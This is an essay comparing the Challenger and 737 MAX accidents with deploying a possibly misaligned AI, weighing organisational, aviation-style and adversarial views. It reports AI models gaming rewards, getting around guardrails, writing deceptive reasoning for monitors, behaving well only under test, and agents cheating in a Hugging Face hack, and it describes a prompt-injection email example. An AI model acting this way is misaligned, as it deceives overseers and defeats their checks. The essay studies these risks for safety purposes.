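# Where the Challenger and 737 MAX comparisons fail for deploying possibly misaligned AI

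## The two accidents and what is being compared with them

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, and its crew of seven died. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both programmes, people inside the organisation had seen signs of danger beforehand, but the organisation went ahead. People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) therefore cite the two cases as precedents for a developer that suspects its own AI system is misaligned and is under pressure to deploy it anyway. Can that developer use the accidents to predict what will happen and decide what to do?

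A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. For example, a model might read a contract correctly but misreport it to earn a better score. Misreading the contract by mistake would not count as misalignment. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether publicly or only inside the developer's company.

### Challenger

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was made of segments stacked on top of one another. At each joint between segments, two rubber seals called O-rings held in the burning gas that pressed on the joint from inside. The second ring was there in case the first failed, and a layer of heat-resistant putty sat in front of both. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

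In 1977, before any shuttle flew, Thiokol tested a booster casing by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its designers had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but the joint opened. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster project, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Thiokol's engineers doubted that the opening would cause significant problems. Marshall's management did not accept until 1982 that the second ring stopped being a dependable backup once the motor reached 40 per cent of its maximum expected pressure. NASA then reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle, and waived its requirement for a backup.

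On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the rings to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Damage stayed rare until February 1984, after which more than half of the missions came back with some erosion or soot in the joints between segments. NASA had probably made this worse by raising the pressure of a test in which technicians pumped air between the rings to check that they were sealing. The higher-pressure air blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rubber through them.

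Thiokol's engineers worried most about the coldest flight so far, in January 1985. They calculated that its seals had been at 53°F (12°C). Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that soot had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it. Cold rubber is hard and springs back slowly, so a cold ring may not keep up with the metal as the joint opens. Boisjoly compared it to trying to seal a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

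A year later, the forecast for Challenger's launch was 26°F (−3°C). The evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA on a conference call not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, disputed the engineers' reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued again for delay, using a sketch of the joint and photographs of the soot. Then Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers reversed the recommendation. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer had spoken in favour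 of launching. Most of the people on the call later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident.

Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its motor was ready to fly, but that night he found himself looking for proof that it would fail, and he had none. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger when asked. The NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not hear about the argument, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

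The records of flights without ring damage offered better evidence. In the discussion that night, the managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, which were spread over temperatures from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights with seals at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above.

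Challenger launched at an air temperature of 36°F (2°C), 15 degrees colder than the next coldest launch, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The seals in a joint of the right-hand booster failed. Hot gas escaped through the joint and reached the external fuel tank, and the shuttle broke up.

### How burnt seals became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that managers in the Challenger case had broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found in the National Archives that NASA had a clear procedure for its decisions and had consistently followed it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) popularised the term "normalization of deviance" for what had gone wrong, in which an organisation comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable.

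In each cycle of this process, a flight brings back a sign of danger, officials formally acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies again. In Vaughan's words, which the University of Chicago Press quotes, each deviation "was redefined as an acceptable risk". This is dangerous because at the next review, engineers compare the new damage with the damage they accepted last time instead of with the original requirement. Each step looks small, and nobody ever decides to accept the total departure from that requirement.

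The O-ring figures show this happening. The original standard allowed no erosion. In March 1984 Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and cited a laboratory test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had still sealed. That left a margin of about five per cent, and NASA approved the next flight on that basis. In April 1985 a ring in another joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and failed to seal. Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. One of the commissioners later suggested to him that the criteria for flying had gone up as the damage went up, and he agreed. The physicist Richard Feynman, another commissioner, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, because each time the shuttle flew with eroded rings and nothing happened, the next flight seemed less risky than it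 was.

Relaxing a standard is sometimes justified. An engineer who studies an unexpected result and finds it harmless is right to worry less, though to the engineer this feels much the same as normalization. Comparing each new anomaly with the original standard as well as the latest one helps tell the two apart, as does asking whether anyone understands the cause. The commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA fully understood how the joint sealed. They relied on the safe return of earlier flights, which was poor evidence about a much colder launch.

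### The 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in a hurry in August 2011. Its competitor Airbus had announced a more fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo, and American Airlines, which had been buying only from Boeing, was about to order it. Stubblefield (2026), in *Boeing 737 Max*, traces the technical problem to that choice. Boeing put larger engines on an old airframe that sits low to the ground, so it had to mount them further forward on the wings, which tended to make the nose pitch up in certain stages of flight. Boeing corrected this with flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to Fortune (2020), the aim was to make the MAX feel to pilots exactly like the previous generation of 737.

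That likeness was worth a lot of money. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without time in a simulator, and Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines cut the price of each MAX by $1 million if simulator training turned out to be necessary. Neither the manual nor the training material mentioned MCAS, so pilots flew the aircraft without knowing that the system existed. (Boeing also kept much of what it knew about MCAS from the regulator.)

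The aircraft carried two of the sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. If that sensor failed, the software would keep forcing the nose down in level flight, and the pilots would have to work out what was happening. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that this could be catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017, formally finding that the design met the safety rules.

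The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air aircraft the day before it became the first MAX to crash. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the part of the tail MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. On 29 October 2018 a new crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and 13 minutes after take-off the aircraft hit the sea with 189 people on board.

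The MAX stayed in service, and on 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began to give false readings after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and all 157 people on board died. Boeing had already sent out instructions for dealing with a false activation. Stubblefield writes that the crew followed them and still could not regain control.

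Authorities around the world grounded the MAX that month. Before letting it fly again, the FAA required changes to MCAS, including making the software use data from both sensors, as Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020) reported. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service on 18 November 2020.

The Challenger and 737 MAX programmes went wrong in different ways, though people tend to cite them together. Thiokol's engineers had watched a part deteriorate for four years and objected the night before the launch. The MAX had no comparable series of damaged aircraft before the first crash in October 2018. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a false activation of the MCAS flight-control system and correct it in time, and the pilots could not question that assumption because they did not know about the system. Normalization of deviance fits the five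 months between the crashes, when the aircraft kept flying, better than it fits the years of design. Anyone who draws a lesson from "the accidents" should therefore say which one it comes from.

### The AI developers' position

The AI case is no longer hypothetical. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, told her that both companies have models far stronger than any they have released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem has a technical solution, while others want the companies to stop training new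 models altogether. Staff are also debating a middle course of keeping future frontier models for internal use.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and the article does not say what share of employees agrees with them. Not every fear about release concerns misalignment, since a model that followed its instructions exactly could still be too dangerous to release to the public. But some of the behaviour she describes is misalignment in the strict sense. The companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at gaming the reward, including by getting around safety guardrails when cheating scores higher. Sources also told her that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a deceptive version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

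AI companies face this pressure too. Employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought their executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson disputed that release is the decisive step, saying that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

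Anthropic's objection is a good one, and is the reason to count internal use as deployment. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the great open problems of mathematics for well over a century. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. So a developer that decides against release may have deployed the model anyway. It was much clearer when a decision to launch a shuttle took effect, because a shuttle on the pad was not yet flying.

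### When an analogy carries a lesson

A lesson from an accident is a claim about what caused it, so it applies to a new case only if the same mechanism is present. Where it is, we should expect a similar outcome or do something to block it. Worried staff and a commercial race make the AI case look similar to the two accidents, but these similarities alone do little to show that the lessons apply.

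Comparing two sensors, as the repaired MCAS does, is good advice because two sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same moment, so a disagreement between them reveals a false reading. If ice jammed both sensors on another aircraft at the same angle, their readings would agree and both would be wrong. The advice would be worthless there, however closely that aircraft resembled the first, because it depends on the sensors failing independently.

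The rule also answers some easy objections. An AI model has no rubber or fuel, but this matters only for lessons that depend on those materials. Lund's job had always been to show that the motor would work, and then he had to prove that it would fail. The same thing could happen in any organisation with a deadline and an impatient customer.

A precedent may answer one half of the developer's question and be useless for the other. Schedule pressure might silence doubters at an AI company just as it did at Thiokol, but the engineer's usual remedy, finding the bad part and redesigning it, has no counterpart. When a mechanism behind the accident is missing from the AI case, we can't infer from its absence that the AI case is more or less dangerous, and we have to look elsewhere for evidence on that point.

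Four differences between the accidents and a misaligned AI might each remove a mechanism that some popular lesson needs:

- Concealment. Burnt O-rings came back in the recovered boosters, where engineers could photograph them and measure the damage. A misaligned AI may hide its faults from the people looking for them.
- Testing. A rubber seal at 30°F has the same stiffness in a laboratory as on a launch pad. An AI model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave well only then.
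- Outside authority. Boeing could not sell the MAX to airlines for passenger service until the FAA had certified it, even though the FAA had delegated part of that work to Boeing's own employees. An AI developer may face no outside body with the power to refuse.
- Irreversibility. After the second MAX crash, authorities could ground the remaining aircraft while Boeing changed the software. A misaligned AI may do harm that nobody can undo, or that leaves nobody in a position to correct the fault.

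## Three views of what the accidents teach about AI

People disagree about what the two accidents, and aviation in general, teach about AI. Some think AI companies are repeating NASA's mistakes. Others point out that flying became very safe because engineers kept finding and fixing faults, and they expect the same of AI. A third group thinks both comparisons mislead because a misaligned AI might try to get past its inspectors, which no aircraft has ever done. Much of the disagreement is about AI itself, and each group makes assumptions about the four differences.

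### A fair warning about organisations

NASA launched Challenger despite years of burnt O-rings and an objection from the contractor's engineers. If the cause was how NASA handled what it knew, the lesson isn't specific to rockets, and a company building AI against a deadline could make the same mistake.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger made this argument about ordinary AI products in a December 2025 essay, which Simon Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger writes about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models don't follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page. For example, an assistant that can read and send someone's email might obey an incoming message that tells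 it to forward the rest of the inbox. Companies still let these models' output trigger actions that matter. Most of the time nothing bad happens, so they relax, or stop having people check at all, because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

Feynman compared the same inference to Russian roulette. These companies are in one respect worse placed than NASA was, because a company that has stopped reviewing its model's output may not know how often it goes wrong. Thiokol's engineers measured the O-rings that came back, so the commission had a record of damage to reanalyse. But Rehberger is writing about unreliable models, and an attacker can trick a model that has no aims of its own. His argument bears on misalignment only indirectly, because a company that no longer checks for an attacker's instructions has probably also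 stopped checking for bad behaviour that starts with the model.

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a forum post from April 2026, discusses how companies test their most capable models. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026 with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. The card disclosed that staff, short of time, had used the model to debug the software for evaluating that same model. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence such software, and wrote that it was monitoring the risk. According to the post, no independent team checked the parts that the model had worked on, and no AI company has a rule for when a model may help to build its own test. The post argues that, as with the O-rings, the organisation recorded the risk and then treated it as a condition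 of normal operation instead of something to fix.

The author also thinks that Anthropic broke a promise. The company sorts its models into AI Safety Levels, which call for stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. In 2023 it committed to defining level 4 before training any level 3 models. Claude Opus 4 reached level 3 in May 2025, and according to the post, Anthropic had still not defined level 4 eleven months later. Outside evaluators typically had only days with a new model before its release.

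The post's remedy comes from Apollo, an earlier NASA programme that flew its missions in steps, each with criteria to meet before the next could fly. When a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crews for twenty months and redesigned the capsule, even though the Soviet Union was racing it to the Moon. The author argues that Apollo succeeded partly because of that pause, and wants AI developers to accept similar constraints. An independent body could stop developers from moving to the next level of capability. Outside evaluators would get at least sixty business days with a model, compared with the twenty that a European Union code of practice recommends. A model as capable as the one under test could work on the evaluation software only if a separate team verified the result. Evaluators would also have to stage scenarios in which the model tries to subvert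 its own evaluation.

The real history was messier, because NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968 before any crew had tested the lunar module, which was running late. The post also says that information about the O-rings flowed upward and that the incentives to launch then prevailed. The Presidential Commission found, however, that the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. The remedy depends on which account is right. If the objections never reached those officials, a better channel to the top might have saved Challenger. At Anthropic the information had clearly reached the top, because the company published it. A better channel would add nothing there, so the most important item on the post's list is the independent body with the power to call a halt.

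Some industries already work that way. In *The gap between systems safety engineering and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a practising safety engineer asks why AI developers make so little use of what those industries have learned. The engineer starts from a principle of Nancy Leveson, an authority on system safety, that safety is a property of the whole system, not its components. Serious accidents tend to happen in systems whose parts each looked acceptable until conditions changed slightly. The 737 MAX is a good example, because MCAS worked as its designers intended but received a false reading.

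In the engineer's view, nuclear power and aerospace are safe because they built institutions on the assumption that complex systems fail in ways no individual can predict, not because their engineers are cleverer. A developer has to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People other than the designers then challenge it. The law holds individuals accountable for safety decisions, and monitoring a system in service matters as much as designing it well. AI companies mostly offer benchmark scores and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The engineer considers both useful but doesn't accept them as assurance, since nobody would let a company deploy a new nuclear reactor around the world because its own staff had tested it extensively and published a policy.

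Others with a background in safety engineering see the same gap. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, notes that the leading AI companies have all published safety frameworks, but that none describes in detail a structured way to identify hazards. Mylius tries out Leveson's method, STPA, in which an analyst maps what controls what in a system, then looks for ways the interactions and feedback could lead to harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, start from the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft flight control and ask how it could support AI companies' frameworks. The forum post *Engineering a Safer World* extends Leveson's approach to the loss of control over AI. It argues that disasters have no single root cause, so analysts should study the many processes that could have prevented them.

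Companies have an obvious reason to skip this work. In *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, Millar (2026) asks why any chief executive would add time and cost to development when competitors would not. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have long argued that AI is a normal technology and usually resist alarm about it, have moved towards this position. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves.

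The safety engineer doesn't claim that any of this would solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend, and concedes that many safety professionals underestimate how new that problem is. The organisational view is therefore incomplete. Even an independent reviewer with a year to examine a model and the authority to reject it would need a test that gave meaningful results, and better governance alone won't produce one.

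### Aviation as a reason for confidence

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, in *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), takes comfort from how aviation became safe. He was responding to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of capability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then continue. Decker doubts the pause would achieve much. He thinks alignment research consists of patching particular bugs, and that nobody will find anything deep without contact with the systems themselves.

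Decker writes that there is no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. When an engine fails because of metal fatigue, for example, the authorities mandate inspections, and crashes from that cause stop. This basic cycle of operating a system, investigating each failure and correcting its cause is known as fly-fix-fly. Engineers can also act before a crash by testing in advance, building in backups and watching for worrying deviations. Nobody today works on keeping flying saucers in the air, but if someone invents them, Decker expects engineers to use the same methods. He expects the same for AI.

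He thinks early AI safety writers show how people can go wrong when they theorise about a machine that doesn't exist. In the 2000s they pictured an agent made of a discrete block of code and didn't anticipate machine learning, in which a system acquires its behaviour through training.

Decker also has a reason to expect the patches to hold. Developers train AI to accomplish the goals they want, and he sees no difference in kind between training it to write code and training it not to kill everyone. The techniques that make a model more capable also align it, so for him an aligned AI is simply a capable one. AIs could monitor other AIs, too. If ordinary dictatorships can last, he argues, one that could read its citizens' inner motives should have no trouble. A pause, by contrast, would let other companies catch up, and they might care less about safety than the present leaders do. (He isn't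 relaxed about AI in general. If it does destroy or enslave humanity, he expects it to do so at the direction of people.)

The 737 MAX partly supports him. Once investigators understood what MCAS had done, Boeing changed the software and the aircraft went back into service. But aviation also has the institutions that make patching work. Bauranov (2026) explains in *Crash Course for Robotaxis* that when one aviation company finds a serious hazard, other operators can learn from the discovery. The United States regulates driverless vehicles as if each company's failures concerned only that company, and the same accidents keep happening. AI companies that kept their incidents to themselves would each have to discover the same faults separately.

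Aircraft engineers also know a lot about what they patch. They may have no general theory of crashes, but they have a good theory of how cracks grow in metal, which airlines can use to decide how often to inspect their planes. AI developers have no comparable theory of what happens inside their models.

One reader objected beneath Decker's essay that AI 2040's slowdown would begin only once capable systems existed, so researchers would have plenty of contact with them. The same reader argued that when developers train a model to answer honestly, they can't tell whether they have changed its aims or just taught it how they expect it to behave. A capable model could learn either, so its capability doesn't show which it learned. Another reader traced the whole dispute to a disagreement about today's models. Decker thinks that current AI is aligned and expects later AI to resemble it, while his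 critics think that current AI is not aligned and expect the same of later AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan share Decker's preference for tackling specific risks, but not his trust in alignment. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which set out their position, described AI as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They think the incidents of 2026 support them in one important respect, because the rogue agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. They would put extra money into control before alignment. Control here means safeguards around a model that don't depend on the model being aligned, and they say it is not a solved problem.

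*Putting up Bumpers* (2025), published on Anthropic's alignment research blog as its author's personal opinion, proposes a more cautious plan for learning by trial and error. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The author accepts that ordinary training may produce a misaligned model and doubts that anyone will soon understand alignment well enough to predict when, so the priority is to catch misaligned models.

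A developer following the plan would train a model to be helpful, honest and harmless, and audit it at several points with many methods at once. Some auditors would try to provoke bad behaviour, while others would examine the model's internal workings (interpretability research). If they found signs of misalignment, researchers would look for a likely cause, such as a badly designed reward, then rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they found none, the developer would deploy the model and keep monitoring it, and would look for causes again if serious warning signs appeared. Anthropic had already done something like this on a small scale. Its evaluators caught partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, an early 2025 model, gaming coding tasks, and the company adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

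The plan depends on detecting misalignment in time. The author thinks some known technique could probably do this if an AI is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm. No single method is reliable enough, but half a dozen good ones together should be. To evade them all, a model would have to plan harm without leaving any sign in its written reasoning or internal workings, and distinguish real opportunities to cause harm from the many fake ones set up by testers. When the essay came out, the author knew of essentially no naturally occurring misalignment that thorough testing clearly could not have caught.

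Unlike Decker, the author doesn't claim to follow aviation's example. The author predicts that developers will understand these models about as well as machine-learning engineers understand their systems today, and much less well than aerospace engineers understand theirs. The plan is trial and error because a deeper understanding probably won't arrive in time.

The author acknowledges that repeated testing can also let a misaligned model through. If every model a developer trains is misaligned, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing every check, a developer who keeps retraining until one passes has a 65 per cent chance of getting a pass within ten attempts. Unlike NASA with erosion, the developer has not relaxed its standard, but it has still selected a model for getting past the tests. The author thinks a full set of excellent checks might hold up for thousands of rounds,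 while a developer with only two or three could fail after a handful.

Having many checks helps only if they don't all fail together. An AI that could recognise tests might beat every behavioural test at once, just as ice could jam both sensors on an aircraft. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. The essay proposes looking for one by having researchers who know all the checks build a misaligned model to get past them. If they succeed, the developer learns what to repair. If they fail, that is only modest evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in many other ways.

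The plan is meant for systems roughly as capable as human experts, and the author expects its assumptions to start failing once AI is substantially better than people at reasoning. The author acknowledges that it will be hard to tell when AI has reached that point, though capability tests, red-teaming and warning signs from earlier models should help. The author hopes that by then developers will have AI systems that can do research and are trustworthy enough to help work out what to do next.

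### A different kind of hazard

Scott Alexander answered Decker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking whether the patching plan would work on Decker himself.

In Alexander's parable, Decker falls into Hell and demons put him to work as a clerk. They are much bigger than he is but so slow that a task he finishes in an hour takes them weeks. They beat him when he makes a mistake or tries to escape, and he learns not to do either. Then he overhears that the roughly ten thousand demons plan to make ten million copies of him and his friends and give them super-strength. He asks several demons how they will stay in control. One says that beatings have fixed every problem so far and will fix new ones as they come up. Another sees no point in theorising about strong slaves before he has some to experiment on, though he might appoint a few as overseers. An old scholar expects insurance premiums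 to keep the slave traders careful. When Decker asks whether the humans might obey only while the demons can punish them, the scholar beats him for the thought and considers the problem solved.

The first two demons are using Decker's own arguments. His good behaviour in Hell is real, and any test the demons set would confirm it. But all their evidence comes from a time when they could punish him, and they want to know what he will do when they can't. Aircraft engineers don't have this problem, because whether a wing holds in a wind tunnel doesn't depend on whether someone is watching it.

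Alexander expects Decker to object, roughly, that a person brings a wish for freedom into captivity, whereas an AI has only the aims that training gave it. He replies that nobody knows in detail what training changes. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. Alexander compares it to punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child might learn that stealing is wrong, or merely become afraid of the parents, or learn not to get caught. A parent watching the cookie jar would see much the same behaviour in each case.

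Some training may make cheating without getting caught a model's best strategy. Developers reward models for passing tests, including a few that turn out to be impossible, and penalise models they catch cheating. Alexander borrows a comparison from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI's future. An honest businessman in a crooked industry loses whenever he tells the truth, and if he can't leave, he will probably start to cheat and find a way to justify it to himself. Alexander's main evidence is the hack of Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on a test. He concludes that AI belongs somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and that nobody can yet rule out any particular humanlike motive.

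Alexander qualifies that evidence in a footnote. Some research suggests that bad habits picked up from automatically graded tasks do not immediately spread to unrelated situations, and AI companies seem committed to removing the impossible test problems. He worries less about one badly built test than about training that pushes models towards unintended goals even when developers run it competently. The incident also fell well short of the revolt in his parable, which he thinks would require an AI with a more persistent task, greater capabilities and an understanding that people would stop it if they found out. The parable gives a reason to distrust one kind of evidence, but it does not measure how likely a model is to have hidden aims.

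Buck Shlegeris, who researches how to use AI safely even when it may be misaligned, objects to the comparison because of how AI differs from other engineered systems, not because of human psychology. He criticizes the safety case, the tool that the safety engineer most wants AI companies to adopt. He argues that safety engineering mostly deals with extremely complicated systems built from parts that engineers understand. An airliner has a vast number of components. Engineers can test them, and the hard part is managing how they work together and making failures rare enough. An AI system may have a much simpler layout, with one model or a few connected to some tools, but nobody understands the inside of the model well, and most of the danger lies there.

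The model may also work against the people overseeing it. This undermines a safety case in a way that complexity does not, because a safety case relies on evidence that an adversary can shape. Shlegeris considers computer security a poor guide too, because most of its difficulty comes from managing complexity, even though it deals with adversaries. Another participant in the same online discussion thought the closest match was how organisations guard against insiders, such as an employee who may be a spy.

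The safety engineer would dispute part of this. The engineer's team already assumes that an autonomous machine will follow its instructions in the narrowest and most inconvenient way when it specifies how the machine should behave. That assumption prepares engineers for a machine that ignores what they meant, but Shlegeris is worried about one that acts to mislead them, which is harder to design against.

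Several people who replied to Shlegeris accepted much of his description but still wanted the comparison. One called the inability to keep AI systems from becoming adversaries a "skill issue" and thought the whole purpose of alignment research was to acquire the skill. This respondent was horrified that there might not be time to become as confident in powerful AI as engineers are in a single airliner, and argued that people notice this by comparing AI with aviation. On this argument, the difference between the two situations is the reason to compare them. Shlegeris conceded that he had assumed safety cases must treat AIs as adversaries, and that in theory some might not need to.

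Another participant in the discussion thought that a developer could probably make a safety case that brought the risk from very powerful, poorly understood AI down to around 1 to 5 per cent. That might be worth accepting if, for instance, a major war were imminent, though the participant still called it horrifying. The Apollo post cites Feynman's finding that working engineers put the chance of a shuttle failure at roughly 1 in 100, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. So this fairly hopeful estimate for AI is no better than the engineers' estimate for the shuttle, and far more people would be exposed to the danger.

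Decker uses aviation to predict how AI will turn out. The people who answered Shlegeris use it as a standard, which can apply to things that work in completely different ways. We can ask how likely a bridge or a vaccine is to kill someone, for example, and reject either if the risk is too high. Such a standard doesn't tell anyone how to make a safe AI, but one participant didn't mind this. If companies got used to making safety cases for today's models, which the participant thought should be easy, they would find that they couldn't make one for a truly dangerous system without real advances in alignment. Another participant worried that a regulator free to decide what counts as an adequate safety case would be open to political pressure.

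### Which differences each view depends on

The organisational view depends most on outside authority, because its remedies give someone other than the developer the power to refuse deployment. It therefore matters a great deal whether such a body already exists and whether one could do the job. The view also assumes that there are warning signs to ignore. An organisation can't normalise a fault it has never seen, so if a model hid its faults well enough, nobody could be blamed for ignoring them.

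Decker's method depends on faults showing themselves, models behaving in use as they did in tests, and people still being able to make repairs after the first bad failure. He doesn't ask for a regulator, although the industry whose record he admires has one. The bumpers plan can work despite some concealment and some misleading tests, provided that at least one check catches the problem before the harm becomes irreversible.

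Alexander's and Shlegeris's arguments both depend on concealment and testing being serious differences between AI and aeroplanes. If misaligned models were poor liars and behaved the same whether or not anyone was testing them, they would be more like aeroplanes than either man thinks. Alexander's parable also depends on irreversibility, because if the demons could put down the revolt, it would do harm but they could learn from it. Outside authority matters little to either argument, since a model that could fool its developer might also fool a regulator, but it matters to people who want to hold AI to aviation's standard, because someone would have to enforce it.

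## Whether the fault shows itself before it does harm

Alexander and Shlegeris both worry that a misaligned AI would hide what is wrong with it, which no aircraft or rocket does. This contrast conflates three separate questions: whether a fault leaves traces that a person could notice before the harm, whether people who notice the traces tell someone who can act on them, and whether the machine tries to remove or falsify them. Better instruments help when people can't see the fault, and better reporting helps when they see it but keep quiet. Neither helps much if the machine tampers with what the instruments record.

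### What people could see before the accidents

The O-ring fault left clear evidence before the Challenger accident, partly by luck. NASA recovered the shuttle's boosters from the sea for reuse, so engineers could take the joints apart and measure the damage. Most rockets of the time did not have their boosters recovered. If NASA had not recovered the shuttle's, the first sign of erosion in flight might have been the loss of a shuttle. Reports of the erosion also got fairly far up the management chain, although the objections raised the night before the launch never reached the top.

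The 737 MAX's fault gave much less warning. MCAS did nothing while the sensor readings were normal, so an aircraft could carry passengers for months without anyone having reason to suspect a problem. The few warnings were sporadic, reaching a test pilot in 2012 and the Lion Air crew who flew the day before the first crash.

Boeing employees kept another warning to themselves. In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, and Boeing admitted the facts in an agreement that deferred the prosecution. The case involved two FAA groups with separate staff and managers. One decided whether a new aircraft was airworthy, and the other decided how much training pilots would need to fly it. To spare the airlines simulator time, Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than a course that pilots could finish on a tablet in a few hours.

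In June 2015 Boeing told the training group that MCAS could activate only during a sharp, high-speed turn that an airliner would not make on a normal flight. This was true of the original design. Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range of the aircraft, lowering the threshold from about 0.6 to about 0.2 times the speed of sound, so that it covered the minutes around take-off and landing. Boeing told the airworthiness group about the change but did not tell the training group.

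In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, whose team was responsible for keeping the training group informed, was flying a simulator when MCAS came on at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, since no one had told them. So far this was an honest mistake. But Boeing admitted that the two men then kept the discovery from the training group on purpose. When an FAA employee asked the chief pilot about that same simulator session, he did not mention the change. He twice asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its report on the aircraft, on the grounds that it operated outside normal flight. The FAA agreed, and in July 2017 it published the report with no mention of MCAS and required only the short course. After the first crash the colleague, by then chief technical pilot himself,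 told the FAA that he had not known about the wider range. (A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022, so these are Boeing's admissions and not findings against him.)

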